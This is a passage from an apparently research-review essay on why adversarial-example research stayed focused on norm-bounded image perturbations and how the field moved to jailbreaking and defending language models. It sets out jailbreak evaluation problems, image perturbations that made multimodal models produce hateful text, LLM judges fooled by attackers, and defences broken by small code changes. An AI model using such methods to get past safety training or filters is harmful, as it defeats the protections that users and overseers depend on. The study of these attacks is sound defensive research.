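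Fear of failure is another reason to stay with an established topic. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) looked for signs of this in about 6.5 million abstracts from medicine and chemistry. They treated two chemicals in the same abstract as linked and checked whether the link was new. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links repeated known ones, 12.4% joined known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed, even though the number of possible new links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones.

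Papers with new links did better when they appeared. On average, a paper that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations, one with a new link 11.00, and one with a new chemical 12.90. But projects that fail produce no paper and no citations. A scientist who wants the most citations on average should choose the new chemical only if

$$p_{\text{new chemical}} > \frac{8.38}{12.90}\, p_{\text{repeat}} \approx 0.65\, p_{\text{repeat}},$$

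where $p$ is the chance that the project leads to a publication. Foster and colleagues doubted that risky projects succeed that often. Prize winners took more risks than other scientists, which suggests that people who gamble are hoping for unusual recognition.

A doctoral student has more reason for caution than this formula implies, because a student needs a set number of papers by a set date. Suppose a student can finish five projects and needs three publications, and that a safe project has a 60% chance of publication and a risky one 39%, which is 0.65 times as much. With the citation figures above, both kinds of project earn about five citations on average, but the student reaches three publications 68% of the time with safe projects and only 30% of the time with risky ones.

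The probabilities are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Someone who must pass a threshold with few attempts will prefer the safer project even when the riskier one is as good on average. A norm-bounded paper is relatively safe because reviewers know the dataset, the perturbation budget and the attack. A paper on a new threat model also has to convince them that the threat matters.

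These effects probably run in the same direction in machine learning, since researchers everywhere build up expertise and need to publish, but their sizes probably differ. Myers's scientists run laboratories with staff and equipment for a particular kind of work, while a researcher on perturbations mainly needs a computer and public data, so changing topics should cost much less than $4 million. Moving to research on real systems has other difficulties, though, such as persuading a company to share its logs.

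Foster and colleagues' analysis of chemical links is a looser comparison. A new defence against perturbations bounded at 8/255 may use a new method to address an old question, and their categories don't distinguish new methods from new questions. The categories also don't measure whether a question is worth asking. Their result supports the claim that scientists are cautious, but it doesn't show that cautious work is irrelevant.

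### How long locked-in students could have sustained the topic

One common explanation for slow change is that students choose a topic, spend years on it and can't abandon it when critics object. The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Assume that every doctorate takes five years, that the same number of students start each year, and that students never change topic. Assume also that after the critique of July 2018 no new student chooses norm-bounded perturbations. If $t$ is the number of years since then, the share of the original students still working on the topic is

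$$s(t) = 1 - \frac{t}{5} \quad \text{for } 0 \le t \le 5,$$

and zero afterwards. It falls by 20 percentage points a year because one of the five cohorts leaves each year.

Constant intake isn't realistic for a field that was growing fast. If intake had doubled every year before 2018, most students would have been near the start of their doctorates when the criticism appeared. The five cohorts, from newest to oldest, would have been in the proportions 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the smallest would have left first.

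| July of | Students left, constant intake (%) | Students left, intake doubling each year before 2018 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 100 | 100 |
| 2019 | 80 | 97 |
| 2020 | 60 | 90 |
| 2021 | 40 | 77 |
| 2022 | 20 | 52 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 |

Lock-in could hide the effect of the criticism for two or three years. An observer in 2020 who saw 90% of the students still on the topic might have concluded that the criticism had been ignored, although recruitment had stopped completely. The last of the locked-in students would have graduated by July 2023, regardless of growth before 2018, or in 2024 if doctorates took six years.

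The publication record looks very different from this. The lists of adversarial-example papers grew severalfold faster after 2019 and have not clearly slowed since. They include many papers unrelated to norms, so the comparison is rough. If intake and the rate of writing had stayed constant, the locked-in doctoral students would have produced another two and a half years' worth of papers at the 2018 rate of one a day, or about 900. The lists have gained roughly 15,000 papers since August 2019, so the norm-bounded share would have to be below 6% for lock-in to account for all the norm-bounded papers.

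Some students would have kept working on the topic after graduating. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) found that some computer science graduates stopped working with their supervisor almost immediately, some stopped gradually over about five years, and some were still collaborating heavily ten years later. These findings are about co-authorship, not topics, but graduates who keep writing with the same supervisor probably often keep the same topic.

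If a fifth of graduates stayed with norm-bounded work for ten years, there would be a fifth as many of them in July 2023 as there were students working on it in July 2018. Work on the topic would then continue at a low level into the 2030s without any new students. That could explain a few norm-bounded papers in 2026, but not growth or even constant output, unless each remaining researcher wrote five times as much.

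Continued recruitment explains the persistence of this research more easily than students finishing doctorates they had already started. If doctorates take five years and each cohort after 2018 had been a fraction $f$ of the earlier size, the number of students would have fallen to $f$ of its earlier level by 2023 and stayed there. To keep the number constant, supervisors had to replace every student who graduated. A student on a five-year doctorate in October 2026 started after October 2021, more than three years after Gilmer and colleagues published their critique.

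The number of students working on norm-bounded perturbations could have risen even if the criticism discouraged some from choosing the topic, because machine learning as a whole grew. If four times as many students entered the field and half as large a share of them chose perturbations, twice as many would be working on perturbations. A count of students by topic and year of entry would separate the two effects, which a count of papers can't do.

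By this calculation, doctoral timelines can explain a delay of up to about five years between a change in what new students choose and its full effect on the number of researchers. They don't explain why students who started in 2020 or 2022 were offered the topic or why they chose it.

### Why new researchers kept choosing it

Students usually choose a topic with a supervisor, who may stay in a field for decades. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024) describes a sequence, expected from earlier work, in which students begin with their supervisor's main topics, move to the supervisor's secondary topics and eventually find their own. If this holds for machine learning, the five-year period in the cohort calculation restarts with every new student.

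Doctoral students may also have little say in what they research. *Why we habitually engage in null-hypothesis significance testing* is an interview study about a statistical practice that critics have attacked for decades. The doctoral students interviewed felt they had too little power to choose their own directions. Some researchers had tried to change the practice but gave up after too much resistance. One interviewee depended on funding agencies and professors, and would apply for whatever had the best chance of a grant. The norm-bounded case is similar, but the interviews concern how researchers analyse data, not which problem they study.

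*Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* suggests that students of very successful supervisors may have another motive, the hope of becoming the next stars of their supervisor's most successful topic. This is speculation, but it would fit a field in which a few early papers, such as those of Goodfellow, Carlini and Mądry, became famous.

Carlini said in an interview that the lessons he had learned over ten years help a doctoral student get a lot done in much less time, and that an hour of his time was worth more spent helping a student than writing GPU code. Most of his 21 papers from 2024 came from such collaborations, in which he attended meetings, directed experiments and helped with the writing.

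Expertise need not hold a researcher to one problem. In the same interview, Carlini recalled only about two papers from 2024 that mainly broke particular defences, and said he had spent most of the year on other questions. When he advised students who were attacking a different kind of defence, the lessons from adversarial examples carried over, but the students had to work out many of the techniques from scratch. Supervisors' expertise probably kept some groups on norm-bounded perturbations, but this is an inference, since nobody has compared groups whose supervisors had different backgrounds.

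There is better evidence that attacks need little computation. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Carlini called the amount of computation for an attack on an image "almost 0". PGD usually needs between 10 and 1,000 steps, and 1,000 steps take a minute or two on a model of reasonable size. A student can therefore test an idea for a new attack the same afternoon.

This is direct evidence that the work needed little compute, but not that people chose it for that reason. The low compute requirement may help explain why people kept attacking and analysing existing networks, but it explains much less about new defences, since adversarial training needs a lot of compute. It also can't explain why people limited the perturbation with a norm, because an attack that rotates a picture or draws a line across it needs just as little compute.

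Funders could have kept people on the topic by paying for it directly or by rewarding proposals that resembled earlier successful ones. In *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, researchers in several countries and disciplines described fitting their ideas, topics and methods to what they thought would win a grant. One said that researchers first ask which strategy will get the money. Another feared that such strategies make science less diverse.

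Some researchers in that study also described writing large proposals to bring in income and spending a small part of it on the basic research they cared about. Adversarial example researchers may have done something similar. A group could promise secure self-driving cars in a proposal and use the money to study how networks generalise, which would explain why so many introductions mention attackers who never appear in the experiments. However, this evidence is about science in general and doesn't show how much money went to norm-bounded work or what the funders asked for in return.

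If grants kept researchers working on norm-bounded perturbations against their own preferences, the effect should fade four to five years after an award, as it did for the NIH winners Myers studied. A researcher who won a grant in 2019 would then have begun moving to other topics by 2024. Researchers could test this by comparing the later work of grant winners and losers in machine learning, as Myers did in medicine, although his figures come from a field with longer projects and might not apply to machine learning.

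Scientific interest is the least cynical explanation, and the one researchers have said the most about. In his 2022 talk, Carlini listed three reasons to study adversarial machine learning: robustness in general, robustness against the worst case, and robustness against practical attacks. Only the last depends on what attackers do. He asked who the adversary was in practical attacks, but thought the field still had a chance there and called for more attacks and defences on practical systems.

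He also named certified robustness on ImageNet as the result that surprised him most. He contrasted the six years researchers had spent training the best robust networks they could with his own team's use of a single diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean up noisy pictures. A person interested in how networks behave would have reason to follow that result. It came from applying a tool from outside the field, after years of refining the same training method had produced smaller gains.

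Statements of interest are direct evidence that some researchers had scientific reasons for working on the topic. They don't show how many did, or whether those researchers would have chosen it without its other advantages. Researchers write such statements partly for reviewers, who, according to Eykholt and colleagues, have their own idea of what a reasonable threat is. Better evidence would come from what researchers do when those advantages disappear, such as whether they continue with the problem once another topic is just as easy to start, needs no more resources and is more likely to get a paper accepted.

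## What changed when language models arrived

The 2018 critique had been public for more than four years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the literature on adversarial examples had kept growing. Soon afterwards, researchers who had spent years on image classifiers were attacking and defending language models. This is a rough natural experiment, because the criticism stayed the same while the systems available to study changed.

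There are three possible explanations for the move to language models, and more than one can be right. If the critique had a delayed effect, researchers should have turned to realistic attackers. If they were drawn to a new subject, their topics should have followed the newest models. If they applied old habits to new systems, their new papers should look like the old ones.

### Who moved and who stayed

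Some of the researchers who had standardised the norm-bounded problem turned to language models early. Croce and Andriushchenko, who had built RobustBench, published an attack on the models' safety training in 2024. The same year, they joined Tramèr and others in creating JailbreakBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks.

Carlini also shifted toward language models and privacy, the subjects of 13 of 18 papers from 2023 and 2024 in Carlini's *List of Publications*. Another four concern evading classifiers, and two of those respond directly to the critics' complaint. One presents attacks that reduce the number of flagged queries, because a website may suspend an account when its filter catches a bad upload. These attacks set off the filter 1.5 to 7.3 times less often, though they often needed many more queries in total. In the other paper, a single preprocessing step in front of a classifier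 made the best query-only attacks up to seven times less effective, until the attacker worked out what the step was.

Workshops changed their themes within two years of ChatGPT's release. *The 3rd New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (AdvML-Frontiers, 2024) was devoted to large multimodal models, which take in images as well as text. The NeurIPS programme lists Kathrin Grosse as an organiser. Her surveys had shown that outsiders seldom get the access that attack papers assume.

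A yearly workshop on adversarial machine learning at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, had the theme "Robustness of Foundation Models" in 2024 and "Foundation Models + X" in 2025. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others adapt to many tasks. AdvML@CV (2026) turned to the safety of vision-language agents. The papers changed less than the themes: the call for papers for CVPR (2025) still invited attacks on ordinary computer-vision tasks, and CVF's *The 6th Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision* (2026) includes a paper on fooling traffic-sign recognition with shadows.

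Waseda University's list gives a rough idea of the mix of papers by August 2026. Of the 40 papers its classifier scored at 90% or more, about nine have titles about language models, vision-language models, or systems built on them. Of the 25 scored between 60% and 69%, about ten do. The classifier was trained on Carlini's older list, in which image papers presumably dominate, so it may score language-model papers lower and miss some, in which case the list would understate the move to language models.

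Work on language models seems to have added to the older research without replacing it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) counts more than 400 papers published in 2023–2025 on attacking language models and more than 200 on defending them, or about 200 a year in total. The general lists were gaining roughly 3,000 papers a year by 2024. The counting rules surely differ, but they would have to differ enormously for language models to account for most of the new papers.

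Others kept studying image classifiers. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reviews and benchmarks attacks that carry over from one classifier to another. Its bibliography also includes a good number of papers on the newer topics of jailbreaks and vision-language models. Nobody appears to have tracked whether funders changed their calls for proposals.

### Why the newer problems are harder

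Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr, who all moved from norm-bounded adversarial examples to language models, think the move left the field worse off. Their position paper appeared in 2025, and the ICML 2026 version is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The paper compares the norm-bounded toy problem with its successors, such as jailbreaks, on how hard each is to define, solve and evaluate.

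| | Norm-bounded images | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | The label is wrong | The answer is "harmful", which has no formal definition |
| What the attacker may submit | Anything within $\varepsilon$ of a given image | Anything |
| Whether the attacker may change the model | No | Sometimes, by further training |
| Who finds the strongest attacks | A gradient-based program | Often a person |
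| What researchers test | A fixed network they can download | Often a closed product that changes without notice |

The second row shows why the norm bound dropped out. In image classification, the bound stood in for a human judgement that the altered picture still shows the same thing, which matters because the correct label depends on the picture. But a chatbot should never give certain dangerous instructions, whatever anyone types. An attacker trying to get them has no original input whose meaning must be preserved, so a limit on distance serves no purpose.

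Without a limit, though, it is hard to decide which attacks count. If someone asks a chatbot to repeat a harmful passage included in the request, a careless evaluator would record a success even though the attacker has learned nothing. Attackers who are also allowed to retrain the model are even stronger. Allowing this for an image classifier would be absurd, since the attacker could train it to be wrong.

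The search for attacks is harder because text comes in separate units. A program can't move a word slightly toward another word the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter. Gradients therefore give poor guidance, and Rando and colleagues describe the existing automatic searches as close to random. Researchers also have to choose a stand-in for the attacker's goal, such as the probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing to help. But a model may begin that way and then produce nothing useful, or it may give the dangerous answer after a different opening.

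This problem also affects defenders. Adversarial training works on images because the training program can generate a near-worst-case version of every image. Defenders of language models instead train on known attacks, add a separate filter, randomly scramble the input, or train against changes inside the model. Rando and colleagues argue that none of these methods produces a system whose security anyone can quantify.

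Early evaluators scored the results by searching the chatbot's answers for set phrases, and most now ask another language model to judge them. The judge can make mistakes, be fooled by an attacker, or share the defence's blind spots. Suppose a chatbot would give 100 harmful answers, and the company adds a filter that recognises 80 of them. If the judge is a similar model that recognises the same 80, it misses the 20 that get through, and the defence gets a perfect score. An equally good judge whose mistakes were unrelated to the filter's would catch 16 of those 20.

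Rando and colleagues go through six research areas in this way, and some of the trouble has nothing to do with the size of the input space:

- **Poisoning.** To measure what corrupted training data did, researchers would train the same model again on clean data. For a large language model one such run can cost millions of dollars.
- **Models that resist retraining.** The defender has to check gradients with respect to the weights as well as the input, and there are often a thousand times as many of them.
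- **Membership inference**, which means working out whether a model saw a particular document in training. A model that knows the plot of a novel may have read the novel, or only an encyclopedia article about it.
- **Unlearning.** The original task was to make a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen a given record, and exact solutions exist. The task now is often to remove a whole subject, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, while keeping the virology next to it.

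They fear that another decade of work may end without meaningful progress. Carlini had given alignment researchers the same warning in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He told them that turning cats into guacamole (a well-known image attack) "is not a real threat", and that his field had failed to prevent it after about nine thousand papers.

Carlini's demonstration used a defence published at a top security conference. The network was 92% accurate on ordinary images, and its accuracy rose under its designers' own attack, a sign that the attack was broken. He changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. Reviewers had missed this error on the kind of system the field understands best. With language models, Carlini expected people to claim robustness without being able to define it, and he expected that nobody would be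 able to check their claims.

### The case that the field is finally on the right problem

Rando and colleagues discuss four views opposed to their own. The most important is that the problems look harder because researchers have stopped simplifying them. On this view, everybody knew that the norm was a simplified proxy. Researchers could have set a similar limit for language models, such as allowing jailbreaks to add at most a fixed number of words, but they have mostly chosen to study attackers who can type anything, because real chatbot users can.

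This is a strong argument, and it answers the complaint from Gilmer and colleagues, whose table of attackers had no realistic scenario in the row for invisible changes. A person trying to get forbidden instructions out of a chatbot belongs in the rows below it, where the attacker may submit whatever works. The difficulty that Rando and colleagues describe then comes with studying a real problem, and an unsolved real problem may deserve more effort than an artificial one that can be measured well. They concede this possibility. Their reply is mainly that a field that can't tell a working defence from a broken one may choose the right problem and still make no progress.

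Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, because a chatbot only needs to withhold some kinds of answer, while an image classifier has to label every image correctly. Several groups have looked for signals inside the model that precede a forbidden answer, so that a program can interrupt it. Rando and colleagues point out that similar detectors for adversarial images once looked promising and then failed, and that a user can split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts.

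Carlini gave a different reason for hope when Adam Gleave asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. He thought it might be a lot easier, because a picture may have a million values that can vary almost continuously, while a prompt may have a thousand words from a vocabulary of a hundred thousand. Such a prompt holds at most about 16,600 bits, compared with 8 million for a picture with 256 levels for each value. But he worried about evaluation, because he could tell within two days whether a defence for images worked and didn't think anyone could do that for a language model.

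A company may also not need a model that withstands every attack, because it can surround the model with filters, monitoring and account bans, which is how Facebook already defends itself against spammers. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but object that it hides the weaknesses from researchers, who can't study a system whose parts the company won't describe. For a company mainly concerned with ordinary misuse, the protection may well outweigh this objection.

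The remaining view is that progress is already happening, because newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues agree that this may be true for typical attacks but deny that it is true for worst-case attacks, since most models still produce harmful answers under some attack. The title of the 2026 version therefore overstates their argument, which allows for progress on average but disputes whether anyone can measure it in the worst case.

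### Narrow problems, and who will check the answers

They propose that each paper state whether its purpose is security or scientific understanding. A security paper may tackle a vague problem if the danger is clear and immediate, while a paper aimed at scientific understanding should choose a narrow, formal sub-problem of the kind that norm-bounded perturbations once provided. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for nearly the same separation in 2018.

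Rando and colleagues add that if researchers can't solve carefully limited problems, they have little hope of solving broad ones. This resembles the older argument that a model must withstand tiny changes before it can withstand large ones, and it has a similar weakness. The broad problem allows tools that the narrow one excludes, such as monitoring who is asking, so a company might manage the broad problem well enough while the narrow one stays unsolved. The record of norm-bounded research does support the smaller claim that a fixed problem makes it easier to check results. AutoAttack could expose dozens of inflated scores at once only because the defenses all addressed the same problem.

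Schwinn and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the history of broken defences, and they expect outside re-evaluation of defences to become rarer. That would matter a good deal, because outsiders made almost all the corrections to claims about image defences. Outsiders could check those claims because the networks were small, the code was public and everyone agreed on what counted as success. Someone checking a defence for a large language model may need expensive hardware, a reliable way to judge harm and access to a product that the company may have changed since the paper came out.

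Outside researchers have continued to check published defences, for both language models and images. Qi et al. (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined defences meant to survive when anyone can download and retrain the model. They found that evaluations can easily make these defences look more durable than they are, and they too advised researchers to limit their claims to narrow, well-defined threat models. Carlini (2024), in *yet another broken defense*, describes breaking an image defence three times, each time by changing one line of code. Its designers repaired it after each of the first two breaks.

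Language models may also make checking defences less work. In 2023 Carlini broke AI-Guardian, another image defence from a top security conference, by instructing GPT-4 to write all the attack code, which it sometimes did faster than he thought he could have. This works best where the goal is easy to state, as it is for images. So the forecast of Schwinn and colleagues seems most likely to hold for defences with a vague goal, which most need checking by an outsider.

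### Which methods carried over

Adversarial training came across with its norm. Since a program can't nudge a word, researchers nudge what the model makes of it. At each layer, a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers, and these can change by any amount. Write $h(x)$ for the numbers that the model has computed from a harmful request $x$, and let $L$ be a loss that is high when the model complies. Training in the model's internal representations, often called latent adversarial training, then has the form

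$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, h(x) + \delta)\right].$$

This is the formula of Mądry and colleagues, with the perturbation applied to the model's internal activations instead of the pixels. Suppose the model's score for refusing exceeds its score for complying by 1.0, and this gap shrinks by up to 0.8 for each unit of $\ell_2$ change in the activations. With a budget of 1.5, the search can reduce the gap by up to 1.2, which is enough to make the model comply. Training then widens the gap, or makes it less sensitive to such changes, until no change within the budget reverses the answer.

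Here the norm limit keeps the search near states that some real text might produce. It can't stand in for human eyesight, because no person sees these numbers, and an ordinary user can't set them. The limit is only approximate, since some changes within it correspond to no text, while an unusual prompt may move the numbers much further than it allows. It makes sense as a training device, but success within it doesn't guarantee resistance to jailbreaks. Work on the method continues, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still cites the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues.

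Attacks using perturbed images were also applied to language models. In 2023, Carlini and ten co-authors tested whether models trained to be helpful and harmless stay that way on worst-case inputs. The automatic text attacks available then were too weak to settle the question. When a model also accepted images, however, perturbing the image made it produce extremely hateful and toxic text. Images are continuous, so the gradient methods of the previous decade worked immediately. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) surveys the literature that followed.

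Gradient-based image attacks on language models don't need a norm bound. If the attacker is the user, nobody else needs to see the picture, so it can look like coloured noise. If the attacker plants a picture for somebody else's assistant to read, a person may see it too, so it shouldn't look odd. The attacker can still start from any ordinary picture and change it visibly, as long as the result looks like something that belongs there. A small change helps in this second case but isn't necessary, much as Gilmer and colleagues found for older systems.

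A challenge at an ICML (2024) workshop on multimodal models still required each altered input to keep a similarity above 0.9 to the original. Entrants could score higher by lowering the model's accuracy or by getting more unsafe responses, and the same limit applied to both goals. The limit is necessary for accuracy, because a model that correctly describes a different picture has made no mistake. It is unnecessary for unsafe responses, because a response is just as unsafe whatever the picture shows.

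Certificates had to be changed more. *AdaptDel* (2025) adapts randomised smoothing by using random deletions instead of random noise. No chatbot in general use has comparable protection. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that most defences for language models have no provable guarantee, and that exact verification tools so far handle only small networks.

### Weighing the three explanations

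The 2018 critique does little to explain why jailbreak research dropped the norm bound. The bound had no purpose there, so researchers who had never heard of the critique would have dropped it too. Many people kept it for image tasks with a correct answer, where it still had a purpose. The evidence that persuasion played some part comes from one researcher's work. In 2021, before ChatGPT, Carlini urged his colleagues to attack real systems, and his later papers on account bans and preprocessing do that with image classifiers.

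The timing best fits the explanation that researchers were drawn to a new kind of model. The CVPR workshop's theme changed every year from 2024 to 2026, each time matching the newest kind of model, and an argument available since 2018 can't explain those yearly changes. Workshop organisers have a reason to choose fashionable titles, so the themes probably exaggerate how quickly other researchers moved.

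Old habits carried over into jailbreak research. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Rando complained that jailbreaks had become a new ImageNet competition, in which people chase slightly higher attack success rates. A typical paper modifies a method already known to work on some model and reports a gain of 5%. Yet researchers testing a defence still mostly use the original automatic attack from 2023 and ignore its slightly improved successors. The contest to find the best attack on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network had ended in much the same way.

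Colleagues who replied to Rando defended incremental papers, arguing that they bring people into a subject and build shared knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agreed, and only wanted people to choose more promising problems where they could. Some inherited habits are also useful. JailbreakBench keeps the common test, which was the part of the older field that worked.

A flaw in the natural experiment makes the first two explanations hard to separate. Language models were new, but they were also the first widely used AI systems that any researcher could attack as an ordinary customer. Someone who accepted the critique in 2019 and wanted to study a real filter or malware detector usually needed a company's help. In a paper that won an award in 2024, Carlini and his co-authors recovered essentially the whole of one layer from two of OpenAI's commercial models for less than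 $20, using the access that paying customers had. Some researchers may have agreed with the critics for years but changed what they studied only when doing so became easy.
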